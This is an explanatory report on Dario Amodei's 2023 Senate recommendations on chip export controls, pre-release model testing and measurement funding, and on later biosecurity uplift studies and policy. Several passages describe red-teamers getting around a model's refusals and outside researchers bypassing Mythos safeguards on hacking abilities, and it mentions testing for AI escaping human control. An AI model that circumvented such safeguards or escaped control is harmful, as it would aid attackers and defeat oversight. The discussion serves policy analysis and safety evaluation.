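# Dario Amodei's 2023 recommendations to the US Senate on the chip supply chain, model testing and measurement funding

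## The hearing and the reasoning behind the three recommendations

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law and made three recommendations to Congress. He said the United States should secure the AI supply chain, which he took to run from chip-making machines to the trained models on company servers. He also said it should require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests before release, and fund the science of measuring AI systems, which he described as still in its infancy.

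Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing; Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws". Amodei testified alongside two academics. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal had helped invent deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. He asked for developers to be licensed and for research on defences against AI systems that escape control. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had worked for a decade on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He wanted a federal agency and the power to pull rule-breaking systems from the market. Amodei had no strong view on whether a new or existing agency should do the job, as long as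 it was done fast.

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. It had launched its chatbot Claude 2 in the United States that month. Axios (2023) described the company on the day of the hearing as having a reputation for slow and careful releases. Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic. Amodei said this sounded broadly correct, and added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware.

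Amodei was warning the Senate about a technology his own company sold. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) addressed why anyone should build powerful AI given the dangers he saw in it. He answered that the benefits would be profound, that an American withdrawal would leave the field to adversaries, and that developing the best remedies for its risks often requires powerful AI.

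### Three growth rates

Amodei's case for acting in 2023, when chatbots still made elementary mistakes, was that AI was improving quickly. He proposed a rough measure of an AI system's power, which multiplies the number of chips used to train it by the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each factor but did not combine them. The combined rate works out as follows.

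| | Slow end | Fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2× | 5× |
| Chip speed, per year (doubling every two years or every year) | 1.4× | 2× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 2× | 2× |
| Product after one year | about 6× | 20× |
| Product after two years | 32× | 400× |
| Product after three years | about 180× | 8,000× |

Even the slow column shows startling growth, but both columns measure what goes into a model. The argument is weak in the step from those inputs to what the model can do. A model with a thousand times more effective computing behind it is not a thousand times better at chemistry or anything else. Amodei was one of the researchers who, at OpenAI in 2018, first documented that AI systems improve smoothly as these inputs grow, and he had seen the trend hold many times since. That is good evidence that the models of 2026 would be much stronger than those of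 2023, but poor evidence about the year in which a model would gain a particular ability, such as talking a beginner through a failed experiment. The two columns also differ by a factor of 44 after three years, so a predicted date could be much too early or too late. Bengio, who testified alongside him, thought that superhuman AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away, because nobody can predict research.

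Amodei's advice to lawmakers, to write policy for the technology of two or three years ahead, holds up fairly well despite this uncertainty. If the slow column were even roughly right, rules written for the chatbots of 2023 would be out of date before an agency could enforce them.

### Three classes of risk

Amodei sorted the dangers by when they would arrive. The short-term risks, already present or about to be, were violations of privacy and copyright, bias, factual errors and propaganda. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, as models became good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, and perhaps to shift the balance of power between countries. Long-term risks came from autonomy, because systems that act in the world on their own could become hard to control and, at the extreme, could threaten humanity. He admitted that unemployment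 fits none of the three categories, since it would take a different form in each period.

Amodei based his case on the medium-term risks because of their "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Congress already had a number of proposals on the short-term risks. He considered the long-term risks real, and had signed a public statement about them, as had Bengio and Russell, but he thought they were too abstract for legislators to address directly. He suggested dealing with nearer dangers first, as practice.

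Amodei's focus on medium-term risks was shrewd for a Senate audience, because senators can picture a bioweapon and defence officials already have a budget for defending against one. It also tied his argument to a date. The areas he named were cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology", and he had his own research on biology to report.

### The biology study

Over the preceding six months, Anthropic had worked with outside biosecurity experts to find out how much its model could help someone trying to cause harm with biology. They used red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly in order to test it. Anthropic reported in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted the day after the hearing, that the work took more than 150 hours. The experts used a secure interface to a version of the model that lacked the public version's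 protective monitoring. They learned how to get around its refusals, and Anthropic used their knowledge to build scored tests.

Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialist knowledge that a would-be attacker cannot look up, which is part of what keeps the public safe. He said current models could supply some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". The post reports that expert-level answers were infrequent in most of the areas studied but not in all of them, and that larger models did better. Anthropic judged the added danger "likely small today" but growing fast. It had also found that changing the training and filtering the model's output substantially reduced harmful answers.

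Anthropic never published the questions, the scores, the areas in which the model did well, or the reasoning that led from those scores to a date. It called the details highly sensitive and offered senators private briefings. The secrecy is hard to fault, because a list of the hard steps in building a weapon, with notes on where a chatbot can help, is itself a hazard. But it left the public with only the company's word for the finding. Amodei reported that every official who received a briefing found the results disquieting, but their reaction doesn't show that the finding was correct. Anthropic also left for future experiments, for reasons unrelated to secrecy, a measurement of how much a model speeds up an attacker compared with a search engine, and without that comparison nobody can say how much danger the model adds.

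### The forecast, three years on

Extrapolating from this study, Amodei told the senators there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. Many more people, he said, could then carry out a large biological attack. That period runs from July 2025 to July 2026. When pressed for dates at the end of the hearing, he named 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024.

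This forecast is hard to score. It is a claim about a risk, so the absence of an attack does not refute it. It also applies only if safeguards are missing, and the big American developers added safeguards. Researchers can still test the underlying claim about capability by checking whether models with their protections off could supply what an unskilled attacker lacks.

Four months before the period began, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that models had gone, within a year, from trailing world-class virologists to comfortably beating them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Novices with a model also wrote somewhat better attack plans than novices without one, but even the best of those plans contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

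Two months later, in May 2025, the company was less sure, and it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these as barriers against using the model for weapons of mass destruction and better defences against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the stricter standard applies whenever the company cannot show that a model is safely below the danger line, and Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The release therefore did not confirm the warning, although people sometimes cite it as the moment the warning came true. One input to the decision was a controlled trial in which help from Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language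 Models* (2026) lists that figure in its comparison of studies without a significance test.

The best evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly split 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

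Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though this difference just missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence, so its results don't prove that AI had no effect. But the raw count matters more for Amodei's forecast than the comparison does. Of the 77 people with the best models of the day and a fully equipped laboratory, 73 did not complete the core tasks, so those models were not filling in all the missing pieces.

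Few people had expected this result. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted, on average, that 27% of the AI group would finish. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. A member of METR's staff was a senior author of the trial.

Models helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The participants knew which group they were in, and a few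 found some of the questions online, but these flaws probably don't account for such a large effect. The two studies suggest that by mid-2025 models had largely closed the knowledge gap Amodei described in 2023, and that knowledge was a smaller part of the obstacle than his account implied. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not.

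All of this concerns models from the start of the forecast period, and the later ones are much stronger. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as able to help with known weapons and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Later that year, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon, a judgment it held "with some uncertainty". This is the closest anyone has come to saying the forecast has been fulfilled, and it comes from the company that made the forecast. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercial DNA, but its evidence on novices doing laboratory work is still the 2025 trial. In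 November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection described a small study of attack planning with no laboratory component and no statistically significant result; Reflection's laboratory trials were only beginning.

In June 2026, 35 months after the hearing, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the danger from AI-assisted hacking had become undeniable and that biological risks "may soon follow". He had stressed the reverse order to the Senate, putting biology first and saying that Anthropic only suspected similar misuse in cybersecurity.

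The two-year version of the forecast was too early. The three-year version cannot yet be judged, though it looks much more plausible than it did in the summer of 2025. A trial like the one in 2025, but with 2026 models, would help considerably in determining whether it was right.

### How the proposals were meant to fit together

Anthropic could make its own model refuse dangerous requests, but it could not control other developers' models. Amodei listed three ways a bad actor could get around a careful developer's safeguards: building a model from scratch, stealing one from a company's servers, or adapting a powerful model that someone had released for anyone to download. Control of chips relates to the first, security at AI companies to the second, and tests before release to the third.

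Amodei called the three proposals "synergistic". He conceded in writing that strict tests might slow AI development substantially. If only American companies had to slow down, the United States could lose its lead to countries with no such rules. Controlling the supply chain would keep rivals far enough behind that the country could slow down without losing its lead. Funding for measurement would make passing the tests meaningful. Without a way to measure the risk, he told Blumenthal, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

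On this account, the plan centers on the tests, and the other two proposals support them. When Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away, Amodei chose the tests and added only that there was not much time. The plan works only if export controls and security preserve a real lead, researchers learn to tell a dangerous model from a safe one while that lead lasts, and Congress uses the time to pass a law. If Congress does not, the lead gives American companies more time to build without making what they build safer.

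## Securing the supply chain: chip-making machines, chips and model weights

Amodei's plan depended on the United States keeping its lead in AI. He wanted to protect that lead at three points: the machines that make chips, the chips that train AI systems, and the trained models on company servers. He told Hawley that production has many more bottlenecks at these points than on the software side.

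Amodei never used the term "export controls", in writing or in his answers, though his recommendation to secure the supply chain can naturally be read as a call for them. Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. When Amodei wrote "export", he put it in quotation marks and meant the theft or uncontrolled release of a model. He spoke of keeping the technology "out of the hands of bad actors". The vagueness of that phrase matters because it covers both a rival government and a lone extremist, and a measure that holds back one may do nothing about the other.

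### Why each layer is a bottleneck

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print the finest patterns, and China has never received one. China has bought an older kind, called immersion machines. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, every chip from companies like Huawei depends on these machines, as does all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The foundation adds that buyers stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines once they are in China. Restrictions on new machines therefore limit China's future chip production much more than its current production.

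Nvidia designs most training chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Russell told the senators that bad actors would need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to develop their own hardware. A government has some chance of tracking chips because they are physical objects and a large training run needs thousands of them.

A trained model is harder to guard than chips or the machines that make them. A thief who copies its weights gets the result of all the spending on machines, chips and training without paying for any of it. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Bengio put the cost of training a large model at about $100 million, and said that adapting a finished one to a new purpose was very cheap.

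### What the law covered in July 2023

The United States already had chip controls when Amodei testified. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nordin (2023) describes this as a break with the Trump years, when Washington targeted individual Chinese companies.

The chip rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. So Nvidia could legally sell chips in China with the same processing power but a lower data rate, which it named the A800 and H800. Both were still legal on the day of the hearing. Japan's limits on chip-making tools had taken effect two days earlier, and Dutch limits followed in September. These are probably the steps by "a number of governments" that Amodei mentioned in his testimony.

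He was backing chip controls by name by January 2025 at the latest, when he published an essay called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

### The exchange with Hawley

Hawley worried about American dependence on China and asked whether securing the supply chain should include limiting or banning components made there. Amodei said he did not know much about that issue. He suggested thinking "in the other direction", about whether American products end up in places where the US doesn't want them, and then turned to the theft of models.

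Hawley asked what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production, and Amodei answered that a very large fraction of the chips pass through the island. Russell said that the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble" if China invaded the next day. He also understood that there were plans to sabotage TSMC's plants, so China would not simply take them over. Amodei then urged faster construction of American factories. He thought they would take five to seven years to build, and asked the others to correct him if he was wrong. He expected the frightening uses of AI in two to three years.

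On those figures, the factories would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030, at least two years after the end of the period he was warning about. They would help protect the chip supply in a war over Taiwan, but would open too late to reduce the biological risk at the centre of his case. Denying China new chip-making machines would also take time to have an effect, because the machines already installed there keep running.

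A ban on chip sales works faster. At Amodei's growth rates for the number and speed of chips, a rival limited to its 2023 chips would fall behind in hardware by a factor of 2.8 to 10 in one year and 8 to 100 in two.

Algorithms double in efficiency each year, so a rival that learns the better ones needs half as much hardware as the year before to reach any given level of ability. An eightfold shortage of hardware therefore delays it by three years. The danger Amodei described arises at a fixed level of ability, enough to guide a beginner through making a weapon. Chip controls can delay a rival's models from reaching that level but can't prevent it.

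Companies could secure their own models within months, without waiting for a factory to be built or an ally to agree, so this measure fit Amodei's timetable better than his other supply-chain proposals.

### Anthropic's security recommendations

*Frontier Model Security* (2023), which Anthropic published the same day, centers on two-party control, the principle behind vaults that need two people with two keys. No employee has standing access to the critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and accept a time limit. Anthropic wanted this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and said even small laboratories could manage it.

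It also recommended two existing standards for secure software development, one from NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. Together they create a chain of custody, a record that links a deployed model to the company that built it.

Two-party control is a good defence against a bribed employee or a stolen password, because one person's credentials aren't enough. It protects less well against a state that finds a flaw in the software enforcing the rule. A chain of custody helps identify a model but doesn't stop anyone from copying it. Anthropic was still putting these measures in place, and said that more capable models would need stronger ones.

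Anthropic was more cautious about mandates in its post than Amodei was in the Senate. He testified that frontier developers "should have to comply" with stringent standards. The company suggested starting with voluntary arrangements and government purchasing rules, and said mandates might be appropriate "in time". The purchasing rules had a precedent in a 2021 executive order, which led software companies to invest heavily in secure development to keep their federal contracts. Because the big cloud companies serve the government and also host AI developers, Anthropic expected purchasing rules to work much like regulation of the whole market. However, they would not cover a developer with its own data centres and no federal contracts. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei still listed strong security for model weights among the rules he wanted, along with regular testing of companies' systems by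 trying to break into them.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can lose control of a model through theft or by releasing it openly, as Meta had just done with its LLaMA models. Blumenthal asked about these models near the end of the hearing, and Amodei's answer was more careful than his written phrase "uncontrolled release" suggests. He said open publication speeds up most sciences, that small and medium-sized open models were not seriously dangerous, and that even the largest released so far carried relatively limited risks. He worried about where this would lead if developers kept releasing larger and larger models.

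Amodei argued that a company cannot undo the release of a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off a user who abuses it. Once people have downloaded the weights, he said, "it's entirely out of your hands". He allowed that someone might find a way to release models whose safeguards are hard to remove, and wanted Congress to challenge advocates of open release to solve that problem. He also disliked the term "open source" for models that large companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because it suggests small developers improving each other's code.

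Open release lets outsiders study the models and helps prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, which was Hawley's great fear. These benefits don't change the fact that a release can't be reversed. The weakness in Amodei's position is that by late 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, where an American rule on releases has no force. Chip controls are one of the few ways Washington can influence how good those models get. They affect the lone extremist mainly through those models, since such a person will never train a model but can download one.

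### Chip policy since the hearing

In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed a loophole in its chip rule by dropping the limit on data rates and judging chips by their processing power. The revised rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip for China, the H20.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. Anthropic supported it and asked for changes, including more money for enforcement. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also blocked sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July.

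That December, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Three months earlier, Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Less than a week after the testimony, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

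In his June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for tighter controls, coordinated among democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. He called two pending bills a good first step. MATCH aims to bring allies' restrictions on chip-making tools into line with American ones, and OVERWATCH would give Congress a say over chip sales. His reasoning had shifted since 2023, when he told the Senate that a lead would give the country "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. In 2026 he also argued that AI would be the dominant source of military and economic power, and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A government that accepts this argument will find it harder to give up any of its lead for the sake of caution.

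The latest change, a rule on remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, using them without importing them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

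Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. One Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023, has a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, but a company could still rent smaller amounts of computing at several unconnected sites, which would be of some use for running models but little use for training them.

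The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes exemptions for US-headquartered companies that report monthly and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can yet measure the effect.

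The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. That control was the only general export rule for trained models, which Amodei had included in the supply chain. The government removed it while tightening the limits on chips.

### The order against Anthropic's own models

Anthropic was itself subject to export controls for 18 days in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter. Press reports traced the order to another American company's warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.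 Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and shut the models off for everyone.

On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. Under the order, it treated a foreigner's use of a chatbot as one. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly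 give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted it already had that power. The November rule largely avoids this problem because it controls the supply of chips to a data centre, not remote access to them.

Amodei had asked for protection against theft and uncontrolled release of model weights. The June order addressed neither, since foreign customers never received the weights. It did show that the government can act quickly on a model when it wants to, but that the tool available is crude.

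### Do the controls work?

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that chip controls had been a major contributor to the American lead, but he gave no figures. The best evidence for his claim is the gap in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China 15%. American companies also spend far more, so the controls don't explain the whole gap. But Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

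DeepSeek is also the favourite example of people who think the controls have failed. In January 2025 it released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, built on a base model it had trained with only 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to exploit a gap in the 2022 rule. This is better evidence that the rule was badly drafted than that a tight rule would fail, but it also shows how much good engineers can do with a limited supply of chips.

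Smuggling is a more serious problem. When Anthropic cited smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia called these tall tales. Soon afterwards the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods, but even 10,000 is several times the number DeepSeek used. Stan reports that US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

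Eight days before the hearing, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, warned in its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) that losing access to China would undermine the money Congress had just put into American chip-making. It objected to restrictions that were broad, ambiguous and "at times unilateral", and predicted Chinese retaliation. The trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wanted national security put ahead of commercial interests. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, went further than the trade group. He called the controls a failure that had lost Nvidia much of its Chinese market and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. If those companies succeed, the United States loses both the revenue and its leverage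 as the supplier.

The association's statement is a weaker argument against a narrow ban on AI chips than it looks, because the Chinese market it described was for commodity semiconductors. Its complaint about the US acting alone is stronger, since a foreign competitor can take the sale, and the remedy is to get allies to adopt the same controls. Huang's argument deserves more weight, but China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022 and would very probably not have stopped just because Nvidia kept selling. Its factories will struggle to replace the lost imports as long as they depend on ASML's older machines. Selling chips to China today immediately adds to its computing power, and Beijing is working to end the dependence those sales create.

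The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but by less than the hardware gap implies. At the rate of algorithmic progress Amodei gave, a fivefold shortage of computing power should mean a delay of more than two years, but China's best open-weight models trail the leading American models by months. Rented and smuggled chips explain part of the difference. Chinese laboratories can also concentrate their computing power on a few models and learn from American ones. Amodei wanted the United States to have a lead long enough to absorb a substantial slowdown at home, but a lead of months would not cover a long slowdown.

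## Requiring models to pass safety tests before release

Amodei's plan centred on tests that models would have to pass before developers could release them. He compared powerful models to cars and aircraft, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. Testers would look first for national-security dangers, such as help with biological attacks, hacking or radiological materials. They could also check for bias, misinformation, problems with privacy, child safety and copyright, and a system's ability to escape human control.

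Amodei conceded that requiring these tests could cause a "substantial slowdown", but wrote that this might be "a necessary outcome" given how much trouble developers had controlling their systems even when they made safety a priority. He hoped that companies would instead race to be the first able to release the next generation of systems safely.

### An imagined model under the proposed law

Amodei wanted companies to deal with dangerous capabilities found during training before training went much further. For example, testers might question a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and find that it correctly answers several questions about steps in making a pathogen that a novice could not look up. He didn't say whether training must stop while the company deals with such a finding, or how often the tests must be repeated.

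When training ends, outside organisations and government security experts run the final tests. By then the company has taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model may pass if the testers leave these refusals in place, but a user may later find a way around them. Almost any capable model could fail if the testers remove the refusals first. Amodei didn't say which the testers should do, though this probably matters more than any other detail. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* had partly answered the question the month before. It argued that auditors must be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen data) to find out what a bad actor could get from it.

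The testers also need a threshold for passing, which Amodei described only as "certain standards". Russell gave the senators an example from nuclear power. He said plant designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit is now once in 10 million years, he said, but nobody could do that calculation for a language model.

It is also unclear which models the law would cover. Amodei referred to both "new and more powerful models" and "all models", and the latter would include a student's project. In its June comment, Anthropic had suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used in training. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about a fifth of that, so the threshold would probably have exempted every model then on the market.

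Finally, models had to pass the tests only before release "to the public or to customers", so a company could still use a failed model internally. That gap looked small in 2023, but it is large now that models write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei reported in June 2026. A company can use a model it may not sell to build the next one.

### Recall, incident reports and the choice of agency

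Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", a means of shutting a system down. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Amodei agreed. He said tests would ideally catch every danger before release and work as "prior restraint". But he expected at least one dangerous model to pass them, so he also wanted a way to recall or modify models after release.

Russell had proposed forced recalls mainly to make companies spend their own money on understanding their systems. He had seen estimates that $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to match human intelligence, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no agency could match that spending. A recall would give a company a strong reason to fund this work, because it could go out of business if it had to keep its product off the market until it proved a fault would never recur.

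All three witnesses nodded when Blumenthal suggested making companies report failures, as airlines report accidents. Amodei saw no real trade-off between such reporting and innovation. Blumenthal then said that Anthropic had used biosecurity experts to test its models, while another company had reportedly used graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei endorsed a very high level of expertise but cared more that the process have "some living element", so that testers could replace a test that turned out to be bad. He compared the field to the first years of flight, when nobody knew which machines would crash.

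Amodei would accept any agency that could act fast, while Russell and Bengio wanted a new one. Russell expected AI to produce most of the country's economic output eventually, and thought an industry of that size needed its own regulator. Bengio pointed out that Congress could not write down in advance every protection the country would need in three years, and that other governments would want one American body to talk to. His first point suggests that the choice of agency matters more than Amodei allowed, because a test that changes as people learn needs an official with the power to change it. An existing agency could do that, but only if Congress gave it the authority and the staff.

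### Whether the tests would protect the companies already in front

Hawley began his questions with Google's stake in Anthropic. He asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine, and Amodei replied that this was not happening at present and that he couldn't speak to the future. Hawley called a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI "the true nightmare". He did not apply this concern to the testing proposal, but it leads to the objection that a leading company asking the government for difficult tests may be seeking protection from competitors.

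The cost of testing is a weak form of this objection. Anthropic's biology study took a little over 150 hours of work with experts, which would cost very little compared with a $100 million training run. Delay is a more serious problem, because a six-month wait hurts a company with one model and little cash more than a company backed by Google. Amodei hoped companies would race to pass the tests, but he did not mention that the first to pass could sell its model without competition until a second one passed.

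Another concern is who would write the tests. Anthropic said in its June comment that people skilled at red teaming worked "almost exclusively" inside private AI companies, so an agency would have to hire from those companies or take their advice. Blumenthal warned that regulators often become captives of the industries they regulate, and wanted to let citizens sue AI companies directly as a check. The witnesses nodded at that too. The objection is a good reason to exempt small developers and pay for independent testers, but not to let a company release a dangerous model because its rivals are small.

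### What else Anthropic proposed in 2023

Anthropic sent its June comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. Four days before the July hearing, Anthropic and six other companies made commitments to the White House. In September, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that later governed the release of Claude Opus 4.

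| | Outside testers | Tests during training | Registration of training runs | What holds a model back | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risk above a threshold without adequate safeguards | Law |
| July commitments | Yes | No | No | Nothing | Voluntary |
| July testimony | Yes, including government experts | Yes | No | A failed test | Law |
| September policy | Mainly for higher-risk models | Yes, at every fourfold rise in effective computing power | No | Missing safeguards for the model's level of danger | Company policy |

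Amodei asked the Senate for a stricter test than Anthropic had requested from the NTIA, but left out much of the detail on how to put it in place. In June, the company wanted "robust but lightweight" assessments that would not undermine American competitiveness, whereas in July Amodei accepted a substantial slowdown. Anthropic had also wanted the government to establish good outside red teaming before making it a condition of release, and to require companies in the meantime to disclose how they tested their models and what they found. Amodei did not propose this sequence to the senators, but he gave them a deadline of 2025 or 2026.

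The most important omission was a registry of large training runs. Anthropic had proposed that developers confidentially report these runs to their government before starting them, and include the computing power, completion date, safety plan and procedures for halting. It had also raised the possibility of tracking transfers of advanced chips. Without such a registry, an agency cannot demand tests at checkpoints, because it doesn't know that anyone is training a model. President Biden partly filled the gap in October 2023 with an executive order requiring developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

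Blumenthal called the White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", and Amodei proposed turning their testing promises into law and adding a pass mark. Anthropic's scaling policy was much more specific than the commitments. It sorted models into levels of danger, and Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked the safeguards for the next level. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge, saying it made little sense to stop alone while competitors carried on. This is a strong argument for the kind of law Amodei had requested.

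### The turn to transparency

In March 2024 Anthropic still expected the law to require some form of outside testing for widely used models. That year California considered a similar measure, SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered very large models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state would have been able to sue them before anyone was harmed.

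Anthropic objected to most of that last power. In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to rely on penalties after a catastrophe and to limit earlier enforcement to a few cases, such as when a developer published no plan or lied about its plan. About a year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that prior restraint was the best case. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic requested, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

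Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency law that makes developers disclose safety practices and incidents but does not require any model to pass a test. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) credits the approach to a group of experts Newsom had convened. Anthropic supported the bill and asked Congress for a federal version that would avoid locking in technical methods that might soon be outdated.

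Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing requirements when he testified in May 2023 (CNAS, 2023). But in May 2025 he told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

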